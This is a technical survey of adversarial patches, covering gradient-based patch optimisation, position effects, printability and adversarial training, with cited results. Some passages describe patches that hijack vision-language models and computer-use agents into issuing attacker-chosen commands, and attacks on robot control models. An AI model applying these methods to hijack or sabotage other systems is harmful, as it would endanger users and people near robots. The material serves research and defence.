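# Adversarial patches: fixed and moving positions, patch size and attack success

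## What an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer, or a specific answer the attacker chose. It may be a block of pixels in a digital picture, a printed sticker, the frame of a pair of glasses or a corner of a screen. The patch is usually in plain view. A person sees a garish square next to a dog and still recognises the dog, while the model may output "toaster". Researchers have built such patches since about 2016, first against programs that classify photographs and later against robots and against language models that take images as input.

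### Images, scores and gradients

A vision model receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which range from 0 to 255 and which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. Many patch experiments use images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 50,176 pixels and so 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes in those numbers and returns one score per category. The scores are then converted into probabilities, and the category with the highest probability is the prediction. ImageNet, a collection of photographs used throughout this field, has 1,000 categories.

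The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, and training searches for good values. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises or falls when that weight changes slightly. Training uses these slopes to adjust the weights repeatedly and reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel. One backward pass through the model gives all 150,528 slopes, which the attacker uses to adjust the pixels.

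Most early work on patches attacked convolutional networks. Each unit in these networks depends on a small window of the layer below, and all the units in one channel apply the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to their own windows. A filter that responds to a diagonal edge in the top left corner therefore responds to the same edge in the bottom right. Vision transformers, which came later, start by cutting the image into a fixed grid of squares. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 squares. The model turns each square into a vector, called a token, adds information about its place in the grid, and passes the tokens through layers in which each token can use information from every other token.

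A vision-language model joins an image model, often a vision transformer, to a language model. The language model receives tokens from the image model along with the user's request, and it outputs text, such as a description, an answer or a command for another program. It produces this text one word or word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate, so an attacker can use the improbability of a whole sentence as the loss to minimize. An attacker with access to the weights can compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.

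### How a patch differs from other attacks

The best-known attack on image models is faint noise over the whole picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for it. Take the gradient of the loss J with respect to the image x, keep only its signs, and shift every number by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

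η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The noise η is bounded in the l-infinity norm, so it may change every input value, but none by more than ε. On one ImageNet photograph, shifting pixel values by a single step on the 0–255 scale changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a standard classifier at the time. The proposed explanation is that networks behave almost linearly. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the average size of a weight is w, the noise moves the score by εwn. This change grows with n, so it can be large even when ε is too small to notice.

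A patch leaves most of the picture alone and changes the rest without restraint. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, blend picture and patch with a mask m, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here δ holds the patch's pixel values and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The patch replaces the original pixels, and in an ordinary image its values only have to stay between 0 and 1. The patch area is the share of pixels where the mask is 1. In a linear model, a patch that covers a share a of the inputs can move the score by at most about awn, so a full-strength patch on 1% of the image can move it roughly as much as noise with ε = 0.01 on every pixel. Real networks are not linear over changes that large, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why area limits the effect of a patch much as ε limits the effect of noise.

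The difference matters once an attack leaves the computer. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network with noise over the whole face that changed each pixel by 1.7 on average. When they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, which would obscure noise that faint.

Another family of attacks changes a few scattered pixels, also by any amount. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel and searched for its two coordinates and three colour values by trial and selection, without gradients. On ImageNet photographs, this misled one older classifier 16.04% of the time. On 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images, success against three networks ranged from 22.6% to 35.2%, and it was about twice as high or more on a noisier version of the dataset.

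Changing scattered pixels can fool a classifier more often than a patch that covers more of the image. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried both attacks on the same two kinds of ImageNet classifier, with at most 10,000 queries per picture. Fifty scattered pixels, 0.1% of the image, pushed the error rates to 98.2% and 95.8%. A square of 20 by 20 pixels, eight times as many, succeeded on 87.8% and 79.5% of pictures, even though the search could put the square wherever it worked best. The comparison is not exact, because the figures for scattered pixels include pictures that the classifiers would have mislabelled anyway. The advantage of a patch is that it is a connected block, which someone can print and stick to a wall.

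A sticker can also be a backdoor trigger, which looks like an adversarial patch but works differently. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) acted as a dishonest company that trains a street-sign network for a customer. They added mislabelled examples to the training data so that a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign changed the network's answer, while accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1%. The attacker could have picked almost any trigger, because the weakness was planted in the weights during training. An adversarial patch exploits a weakness that nobody planted in an honestly trained model, so its pattern has to come from optimisation.

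Readable text can also mislead a vision model. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, responds to written words as well as to the things they name. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* describes a unit in CLIP that responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and the researchers used it to make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. They compared such attacks with adversarial patches and noted that pen and paper are enough for a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which written words cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) lists earlier work in which text in a scene redirects what a robot does. Such text has a size and a position too, and some attackers use software to choose the wording and the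 spot. But its effect comes from what the words mean, which a person can read, while the pixels of an optimised patch need not mean anything to people.

### Four questions about any attack

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Croce and colleagues define theirs by the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the permitted changes. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, also considers whether the attacker tailors the attack to one image or needs it to work across many. For patches, it makes sense to consider position separately.

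1. What does the attacker know? An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients through the model under attack. Others can only submit pictures and look at the scores, as Croce and colleagues did, or optimise a patch on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. In the *FACESEC* tests of attackers without full access, knowing the network's architecture helped significantly more than knowing its training data.

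2. Which pixels does the attacker control? This covers the patch area, given as a percentage of the model's input image, and also shape, permitted colours and forbidden zones. Someone with a sticker can alter a road sign but not the sky behind it. Karmon and colleagues kept their patches, about 2% of the image, off the main object altogether.

3. Does the attacker know where the patch will be? A stationary patch is one that the attacker optimises for a single known position and uses there. If the attacker optimises the position along with the pixels, it is a chosen-position patch, like the squares of Croce and colleagues. A moving patch has to work at positions drawn at random, with one pattern for all of them; it need not move while anyone is watching. A printed patch in front of a camera is a physically moving patch, because its place, size and angle in the image change as the camera or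 the object moves.

4. What counts as success? An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output and a targeted attack demands a particular one. A universal patch has to work on images or user requests that played no part in its optimisation. The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the chosen criterion, and since criteria differ between studies, two rates of 90% can describe attacks of very different strength.

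### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

The eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues were among the first attacks of this kind to work on physical objects. The researchers, who had white-box access to their face-recognition networks, printed patterned frames for about $0.22 a pair, glued them onto real glasses, and wore them in front of a camera. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image. Dodging, the researchers' term for an untargeted attack, succeeds when the network identifies the wearer as somebody else. It worked in 97% to 100% of photographs in five of six pairings of wearer and network.

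The sixth pairing failed completely at first. The network had been trained on photographs of the lab group, in which this wearer was the only person with glasses, and the researchers suspect that it had come to associate glasses of any kind with him. With larger frames that covered 10% of the image, he dodged recognition in 80% of photographs.

Impersonating a randomly assigned person was less reliable, with success ranging from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and target. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs, but in only 48.48% when the system required a minimum probability before accepting a match.

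Software had already aligned every face to a standard pose, so the glasses always landed on nearly the same pixels. During optimisation, the researchers shifted the frames by no more than three pixels and rotated them by no more than four degrees. In the terms above, the glasses were close to a stationary patch.

Road signs are harder to attack because the viewing distance and angle change as a car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier output "Speed Limit 45". They first ran a separate optimisation to find where on the sign stickers would be most effective, then optimised the pattern over many photographs of the sign taken from different distances and angles. The attack worked in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the lab,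 from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car.

The researchers controlled the sign's position in these tests by cropping every image by hand, so that the sign filled the classifier's input as it had during optimisation. When they cropped more loosely, with most of the sign still in view, the targeted success rate averaged 70%, against 100% in the lab test with careful crops. For a second classifier it was 60%, against 80%. With the looser crops, the two classifiers still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A driving system would also have to find the sign in the scene before classifying it, which the experiment left out.

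In both cases the attacker knew which object would carry the patch. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption with a universal patch designed to work in any scene and at any position. It reports that this patch had to be significantly larger than one used for an untargeted attack on a single image at a single location. The two attacks differ in too many ways to tell how much of the extra area is due to position. A 2023 experiment on a vision-language model compared stationary and moving patches directly, and found that a stationary patch needed to cover 7% of the image and a moving patch 51%.

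## How a patch is optimised

An attacker with white-box access can make a patch with a short loop built on the masking formula given above, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ. The patch δ starts out black, grey or random, and the loop then repeats five steps:

1. Paste the patch into the picture to get the composite image x′.
2. Run the model on x′ and compute an objective J, which is higher the closer the output comes to what the attacker wants. (Most software minimises a loss instead, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed.)
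3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the patch. The patch reaches the model only where the mask is 1, so this is the gradient at x′ multiplied by the mask, m ⊙ ∇J.
4. Take a small step in that direction: δ ← δ + α · (m ⊙ ∇J), where α is the step size.
5. Clip every value in δ to the range from 0 to 1, so that the patch remains a possible image.

Optimisation stops when the model gives the desired output with enough confidence, or after a fixed number of rounds. Some attacks use an image generator to produce the patch instead of adjusting its pixels directly.

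### A gradient step on four pixels

Take a grey picture of four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and a classifier with only two categories, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels:

dog = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₄

toaster = x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄

The picture scores 2.9 for "dog" and 0.7 for "toaster". With two categories, the probability of "toaster" is P = 1 / (1 + e^(dog − toaster)), which comes to 10%.

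The patch covers the last two pixels and starts as mid-grey, 0.5 and 0.5. That alone raises P to 14%. The objective is log P, and its slope for each pixel is (1 − P) times the difference between the pixel's toaster weight and its dog weight. The differences are −2, 0, 2 and −2, and 1 − P is 0.858, so the gradient is (−1.72, 0, 1.72, −1.72). Darkening the first pixel would help as much as changing the third or fourth, but the attacker does not control the first pixel, so the mask sets its slope to zero.

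With a step size of 0.2, the third pixel rises by 0.34 and the fourth falls by 0.34. A second step would take them to 1.09 and −0.09, and clipping returns them to 1 and 0.

| | Patch pixels | Dog score | Toaster score | P(toaster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 14% |
| After step 1 | 0.84, 0.16 | 2.46 | 2.03 | 39% |
| After step 2, clipped | 1.00, 0.00 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 55% |

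The prediction is now "toaster". No further step can improve the patch, because one pixel is already fully white and the other fully black. Without clipping, the loop could push P arbitrarily close to 100%. To raise P further with valid colours, the attacker would need another pixel.

### One image and one position

Karmon and colleagues ran this kind of loop on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Their patch measured 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and sat near a corner. Each run used one photograph, one position and one target category.

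Their objective has two parts. It raises the score of the target category and lowers the score of the original one:

J = score(target | x′) − score(original | x′)

These are the raw scores, before the conversion to probabilities, a choice that the researchers say speeds up the search. In the toy example, the raw difference would give the two patch pixels slopes of 2 and −2 at every step, while the slopes of log P shrink as P grows. (The algorithm printed in the paper differs a little from this formula: it subtracts the score of whichever category currently leads, and its update has the wrong sign.)

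A run ended when the target category reached 90% probability, or after 10,000 steps. About 79% of runs reached that probability. The target was the top prediction in 91% of runs, and the classifier's answer changed from the original in 98%. But these patches could have pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which ordinary image files can't hold.

The paper compares valid and invalid values only for universal patches, which the researchers optimised by sampling a new photograph and a new position at every step. They made patches for 14 target categories and tested each one in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

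| Criterion | Values outside 0–1 allowed | Valid values only |
|---|---|---|
| Target category with at least 90% probability | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target category is the top prediction | 89% | 74.1% |
| Any prediction other than the original | 100% | 78.9% |

Clipping therefore lowers the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points on these criteria. For a patch made for one image and one position, the best figures with valid colours come from a paper on defences, *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018). They ran the LaVAN attack on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, with a random position near the border and at most 1,000 steps for each photograph. A 42-by-42 patch, which covers 2% of the image, cut the accuracy of Inception v3 from 75.61% to 11.00%, a loss of about 85% of its correct answers. Accuracy is the most lenient of the three criteria in the table,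 because any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker.

### One patch for many scenes

For their universal patch, Brown and colleagues define an operator A(δ, x, l, t), which rotates and resizes the patch δ by a transformation t and pastes it into image x at location l. The patch they look for maximises an average:

maximise over δ: E [ log P(target | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

E is the expected value over random images, locations and transformations. Only the first step of the loop has to change. In each round, the program picks a random image and a random location, angle and size for the patch, rather than reusing the same image and location, and moves the mask to match. It then backpropagates the gradient through the rotation and resizing to the patch's pixels. One random sample gives a noisy estimate of the average gradient, and programs often average several samples before each update.

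In the toy example, suppose the grey starting patch must work at two positions, covering pixels 3 and 4 at the first and pixels 2 and 3 at the second. The gradient for the patch's two pixels is (1.72, −1.72) at the first position, as before, and (0, 1.76) at the second, so the average is (0.86, 0.02). The patch's second pixel hardly changes, because it should get darker for one position and brighter for the other. The first pixel changes half as fast as it would for the first position alone. The finished patch from the table gives P = 5% at the second position, which is lower than with no patch.

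The general method is expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced for faint noise on whole images and objects. The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations, draws new ones at each gradient step, and optimises the average result. For flat images, the transformations were rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original size, small changes in brightness, random pixel noise, and any shift that kept the picture in the frame. The researchers made 1,000 adversarial images, each with a random target category, and tested each under 1,000 new transformations. On average, Inception v3 classified the transformed images as the target category 96.4% of the time.

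For solid objects, the transformation includes rendering a textured shape from a random viewpoint. In one experiment, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised for the category "rifle". In 100 photographs from many angles, the classifier chose "rifle" in 82, another wrong category in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball optimised to pass as an espresso was classified as one in 59 of 100 photographs.

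Athalye and colleagues observe that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so an image that must stay adversarial after rotation, shifting and resizing needs more change than one that must do so after rotation alone. Success is not guaranteed outside the chosen range, and a patch with a good average can still fail at particular positions within it. The logarithm helps with this second problem because the factor 1 − P gives most weight to the draws on which the patch still fails.

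Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much less often an attack succeeds when one patch has to work on many aerial images. They placed simulated two-metre decals on vehicle roofs to make a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, miss the vehicle. They chose 24 frames in which the model had found the vehicle. The attack succeeded on all 24 when each frame had its own patch, and on 58.3% with a single patch optimised over 855 other views. Both attacks used the same loss function and placed no limit on the patch's colours.

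The difference was larger outside the decal, where the single-frame patches erased 47.0% of the vehicle pixels and the shared patch erased 6.5%. The researchers attribute this to requiring one pattern to fit every vehicle, altitude and placement, since the shared patch did little better on its own training views. Their test changes the picture and the placement together, so it cannot isolate the effect of an unknown position.

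Brown and colleagues also printed their patch as a sticker on a standard colour printer and put it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. Without the sticker, VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of the table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker in view, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the networks used to optimise the sticker, so this was a white-box attack. The sticker also had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app that had not been used to optimise it, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

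### Labels, boxes and sentences

The definition of J depends on the model's output, but the rest of the loop can stay the same. For a classifier, a targeted attack raises the probability of the chosen label, and an untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct one.

An object detector considers many candidate boxes in each image and draws labelled boxes around the objects it finds. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked YOLOv2, a detector that divides the image into a grid and proposes five boxes in each cell. Every box has an object score, the probability that it contains any object, and a class score for each category. They wanted a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person could hold in front of the body to avoid detection. They updated the patch with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size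 for each pixel.

"Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras" (2019) compares three losses for optimising a patch, using photographs of pedestrians. At a threshold where the detector found everyone in the unaltered photographs, it still found 87.14% of people when the patch was random noise. Lowering the class score for "person" cut this to 77.58%, and lowering the product of the object score and class score cut it to 39.31%. Lowering the highest object score in the image worked best, cutting it to 26.46%. The attacks that used the class score tended to make the detector assign people to another category, and one of the patches came to look like a teddy bear.

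Lowering the highest detection score in each picture gives a gradient only through the box that currently has that score. *CDUPatch* (2025), an attack on detectors that combine ordinary and infrared cameras, lowers the average score of all the boxes instead.

For a vision-language model, the target may be a whole sentence or a command. Write the target as tokens y₁ to yₙ, here meaning words or word fragments. The objective adds up their log-probabilities:

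J = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x′, request, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and the program supplies those tokens from the target, even where the model would have written something else. With this technique, called teacher forcing, a single pass through the model scores the entire target. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called Behaviour Matching, which adds up this objective over a large set of user requests so that the patch works whatever the user asks.

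Every token in a long target needs a high probability, because the probability of the whole target is the product of its token probabilities. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Their targets were commands of 33 and 52 tokens, and they stopped optimising only when every token had a probability above 99%. An agent that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would then write the full 52-token command at least 59% of the time. At 90% per token, it would do so 0.4% of the time.

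The attack altered about a seventh of the screenshot and kept the change to each pixel small, so it is a cross between a patch and faint noise. After every step, the optimisation rounded the pixel values to whole numbers, because screenshots store them that way. Optimising for one request and one screen took up to 600 steps for a desktop background and up to 3,000 for an image in a social media post. Optimising for 144 combinations of request and screen took about 20,000 steps for the background and about 28,000 for the social media image.

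### Models the attacker cannot open

An attacker who has to rely on transfer usually optimises the patch on an ensemble of several models, averaging the objective over the models as well as over images and positions. Brown and colleagues optimised one patch jointly on five ImageNet classifiers. To test transfer, they optimised a patch on four of the classifiers and evaluated it on the fifth, which it also fooled if it was large enough.

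Ensembles have worked less well for exact text. Aichberger and colleagues optimised a single image region on three versions of Llama 3.2, a family of vision-language models, which took about 74,000 steps. It produced the full command on all three at least nine times out of ten. The attack failed on a fourth version that was left out of the optimisation, though the command became slightly more probable. Getting dozens of tokens exactly right is much harder than changing one label, which may explain the difference, but the models and the pixel limits also differ.

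Another approach is to change the objective. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The attackers have gradients for only one such model. They use the same masked image and average over random placements as Brown and colleagues, but J measures how far the patch moves the model's features, its internal description of the image, from those of the clean image, instead of measuring the effect on the output.

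A patch optimised on one model may also work on another because the models' features are similar. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map from one model's features to another's accounted for about 65% of the variation. If the second model's features are roughly a fixed linear function of the first's, a large enough shift in the first must cause some shift in the second, unless the map shrinks shifts in that direction. To find shifts that transfer, the researchers also add faint noise that works against the patch, and optimise the patch to succeed despite it. The resulting patches transferred across models and tasks and to physical robots. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it makes the robot fail but doesn't control what the robot does instead.

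### Terms for printing

A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and a camera blurs fine detail. Attackers who plan to print a patch therefore often subtract two penalties from the objective. Both go back to the printed eyeglass frames of 2016. Thys and colleagues write them as follows:

non-printability = Σ over pixels p of min over colours c of |p − c|

total variation = Σᵢⱼ √( (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

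The first penalty adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour c on a list of printable colours. For the eyeglass frames, this list came from printing a palette, photographing it, and reducing the result to 30 colours. The second penalty grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patches. The finished toy patch, a white pixel next to a black one, has the largest variation two pixels can have, so this penalty would pull both back towards grey.

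Smoothness matters more as the camera gets further away. In the aerial simulation, the two-metre decal was 256 pixels wide, and each pixel of the camera image covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. Each camera pixel therefore spanned about seven decal pixels in either direction, so any pattern finer than that would average out before it reached the model.

Both penalties are still used, for example in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), but they limit the patterns an attacker can choose. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) attributes the failure of its printed patches to the restriction on colours. Those patches never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign to the required 50%. Paper, lighting and camera also alter a printed patch, so the colour restriction may not be the only cause.

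Shrestha and colleagues measured the combined effect of such limits in simulation by comparing an unrestricted patch with one that had to be smooth, use few colours and resemble an ordinary vehicle marking. With everything else equal, the attack success rate on one segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. The restrictions also reduced the number of values the optimiser could adjust freely from 196,608 to 378.

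Athalye and colleagues instead treated the printer's colour errors as one more random transformation. They multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, shifted it by up to 0.15, and looked for a pattern that survived these changes. This approach suits a printer whose colours vary from one print to the next, as theirs did. Brown and colleagues used no printability term, and suggest that this may be why their sticker had only a limited effect on the app.

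Optimising a patch with colours measured from a print does not always make it stronger. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed versions about 46% less vivid than the originals. They then optimised patches with either the measured colours or a standard set of evenly spaced ones, three times each, and tested them in simulation. The measured colours gave clearly higher attack success on three of six ordinary segmentation models, but lower success on two of four detectors and on a model that finds objects from a text description.

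None of the attacks worked in the final test, which used photographs of die-cast model vehicles with printed decals stuck on them. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so this result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

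## Fixed, chosen and random patch positions

Every step of the optimisation loop needs a mask that sets the patch's position. Papers call this position fixed, optimised or random, but the difficulty of the attack depends on when the attacker learns the position.

| Kind of patch | What happens first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-position | The attacker searches for a position and pixels together | The patch goes to that position |
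| Stationary | The attacker learns the position | The attacker optimises the pixels for it |
| Moving | The attacker finishes the pixels | A random draw sets the position |

*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) classifies attacks by whether the attacker optimises the pattern, the location or both. In this scheme, fixed and moving patches are both pattern-only attacks, although one can be much harder than the other.

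### Why the order is always the same

Take all patches of one size, and let S(p, l) be the success rate of patch p at position l. An attacker who chooses everything gets the highest value of S anywhere. An attacker who faces a random but known position can use the best patch for each position, and so gets the average of those maxima. An attacker who has to finish the patch first gets the highest average that any single patch can reach. These quantities always stand in the same order:

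max over l and p of S(p, l) ≥ average over l of [max over p of S(p, l)] ≥ max over p of [average over l of S(p, l)]

Both inequalities follow from comparing success rates with B(l), the best success rate that any patch reaches at position l. The left one holds because the largest B(l) is at least as large as the average B(l). The right one holds because S(p, l) is at most B(l) for every patch p at every position l, so even the best patch's average over positions cannot exceed the average B(l).

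The gap between the stationary and the moving case is what the attacker gains by learning the position before choosing a patch. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. It can be zero but not negative, because the attacker could always ignore the information.

Suppose there are two positions and three patches:

| Patch | Success on the left | Success on the right | Average |
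|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker who can choose the position puts A on the left and always succeeds. An attacker who learns the position in advance also always succeeds, by using A on the left and B on the right. An attacker who must pick a patch before learning the position does best with C, which succeeds 60% of the time. Optimising for one position at a time would never find C, because it is not the best patch for either position. If B worked only 80% of the time on the right, the success rates would differ in all three cases: 100% with a chosen position, 90% with a known one and 60% with an unknown one.

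If a moving patch that covers 20% of the image succeeds 90% of the time, then stationary patches of that size succeed at least 90% of the time on average. The smallest area needed for a given success rate is therefore no larger for stationary patches than for a moving patch, and choosing the position can reduce it further but can't increase it.

The inequality does not determine how much larger the area has to be. If C worked 100% of the time on both sides, the gap in the example would vanish. At the other extreme, each pattern might work at only one position. With n equally likely positions, a moving patch can always reach at least 1/n of the chosen-position success rate, because the attacker can use the best patch for the best position, and it will land there 1/n of the time. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 pixels in 30,625 positions, so the two success rates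 could be equal or differ by a factor of up to 30,625, and the actual gap has to be measured in experiments.

The inequality compares averages over positions, so a stationary patch in an unfavourable spot can do worse than a moving patch does on average. Karmon and colleagues' patches for a single position near a corner had a 79% success rate at the 90% probability threshold. Their universal patches, with the same unrestricted pixel values, had a rate of only 43% in the bottom right corner, so the stationary patches did much better where the two kinds sat in similar places. However, the universal patches met the threshold at 83% of positions when tried at every second pixel across the test photographs, and comparing that figure with the 79% would make the universal attack, which is harder, look more successful.

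### Positions the attacker chooses

The most thorough way to choose a position is to try them all. Before designing their defence, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) did this in *Minority Reports Defense* for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. For each image, they picked a target category that the classifier considered very unlikely, then optimised a patch separately at every possible position, for up to 150 steps each. They counted the attack as a success if any position produced the target category.

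| Patch | Patch area | Success on MNIST (handwritten digits) | Success on Fashion MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2.0% | 19% | 27% |
| 5 × 5 | 3.2% | – | 50% |
| 6 × 6 | 4.6% | 45% | 60% |
| 8 × 8 | 8.2% | 80% | – |

A 6-by-6 patch could successfully attack 45% of the digits. On average, 41 of the 529 possible positions worked for these digits, or about 8%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 3.5%, which is how often the attack would succeed at a random position that the attacker knew in advance, compared with 45% if the attacker could choose the position. A moving patch could also do no better than 3.5%, provided the search missed few workable positions. Choosing the position made a large difference in this experiment, but the classifier had seen partly covered digits in training, which may have made it harder to attack from most positions.

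Trying every position takes little computation on tiny images but a lot on large ones. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used a local search instead. They attacked classifiers of 32-by-32 images from CIFAR-10 and from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image. Each patch was untargeted and made for one image. It started at a random position outside the central 10 by 10 pixels, which were excluded so that the patch could not hide the object. After each gradient step, they tested moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the move that raised the loss most, if any did. This takes five forward passes per step, compared with one for a patch that doesn't move.

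Attack success generally rose with patch size, but on GTSRB it fell slightly for the largest patches, 11 by 11 pixels. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because these patches had less room to move. The permitted border is exactly 11 pixels wide, so a patch of that size can move only along it. This leaves 84 possible positions, compared with 336 for an 8-by-8 patch.

Having less room to move a larger patch would not hurt an ideal attacker. Every permitted place for a smaller patch lies inside a permitted place for an 11-by-11 one, so the larger patch could copy the smaller one and fill the remaining pixels with the original image. If lack of room does explain the drop, it made the search harder without lowering the best possible success rate. The inequality compares the best possible patches, while experiments measure the patches that an optimiser finds.

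*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) raises a related objection to this method. A pattern optimised at one position tends to suit only the area around it, so the patch soon stops moving and may never reach the best position in the image. Restarting from several random positions, as Rao and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Croce and colleagues choose positions by random search, which suits positions because they take only whole-number values. Their program changes either the location or the pattern at each step and keeps the change if it helps the attack. Random search did much better than the method of Rao and colleagues when neither had access to gradients and the latter had to estimate them.

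*InfraQR* (2026), an attack on vision-language models that read infrared images, searches for the patch's position and its pattern separately. The program first slides a plain grey square along the edge of the image and finds where it most weakens the match between the image and its correct description, as measured on a substitute model. It then keeps that position and optimises the pixels. The first stage takes little compute because it needs no gradients, but the best place for a grey square need not be the best place for an optimised pattern.

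An attacker can also choose the position after finishing the patch. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the robot control model FastWAM completed 76% to 85.25% of its tasks with a patch at one of three spots on the table, but 35.25% with the same patch at a position tied to an object in the scene.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, mapped S(p, l) for finished patches on a large scale. They pasted existing universal patches onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel and recorded the outputs of ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Two of the patches, optimised for the categories "plate" and "electric guitar", behave a little like C and A in the example above. At 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, the guitar patch caused an error at one or more of the tested positions in 94% of photographs, compared with 84% for the plate patch,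 so it was the better choice for an attacker who can choose the position. At a single random position, the plate patch did better, with 39% against 32%.

The figures for the best position probably overstate the effect of the patterns themselves. With thousands of positions tried per photograph, some errors must come from covering part of the object, and the benchmark has no plain square for comparison. Even patches of 10 by 10 pixels, 0.2% of the image, caused an error in at least one position in about 70% of photographs. An attacker who cannot query the classifier gains less from choosing the position. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate segmentation model to place the plate patch where it covered the most object pixels, which raised its success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%.

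### Training against chosen positions

Rao and colleagues developed their attack mainly for adversarial training, in which each batch contains attacked images with their correct labels and the program makes new attacks as the weights change. Half the images in each of their batches were clean. The researchers trained separate networks on patches at a fixed position near the top left corner, at random positions and at optimised positions, then attacked each network in all three ways. The table gives the error rates, so lower numbers mean a more robust network.

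| Training | CIFAR-10: fixed | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: optimised | GTSRB: fixed | GTSRB: random | GTSRB: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Fixed position | 63.4% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Random positions | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimised positions | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

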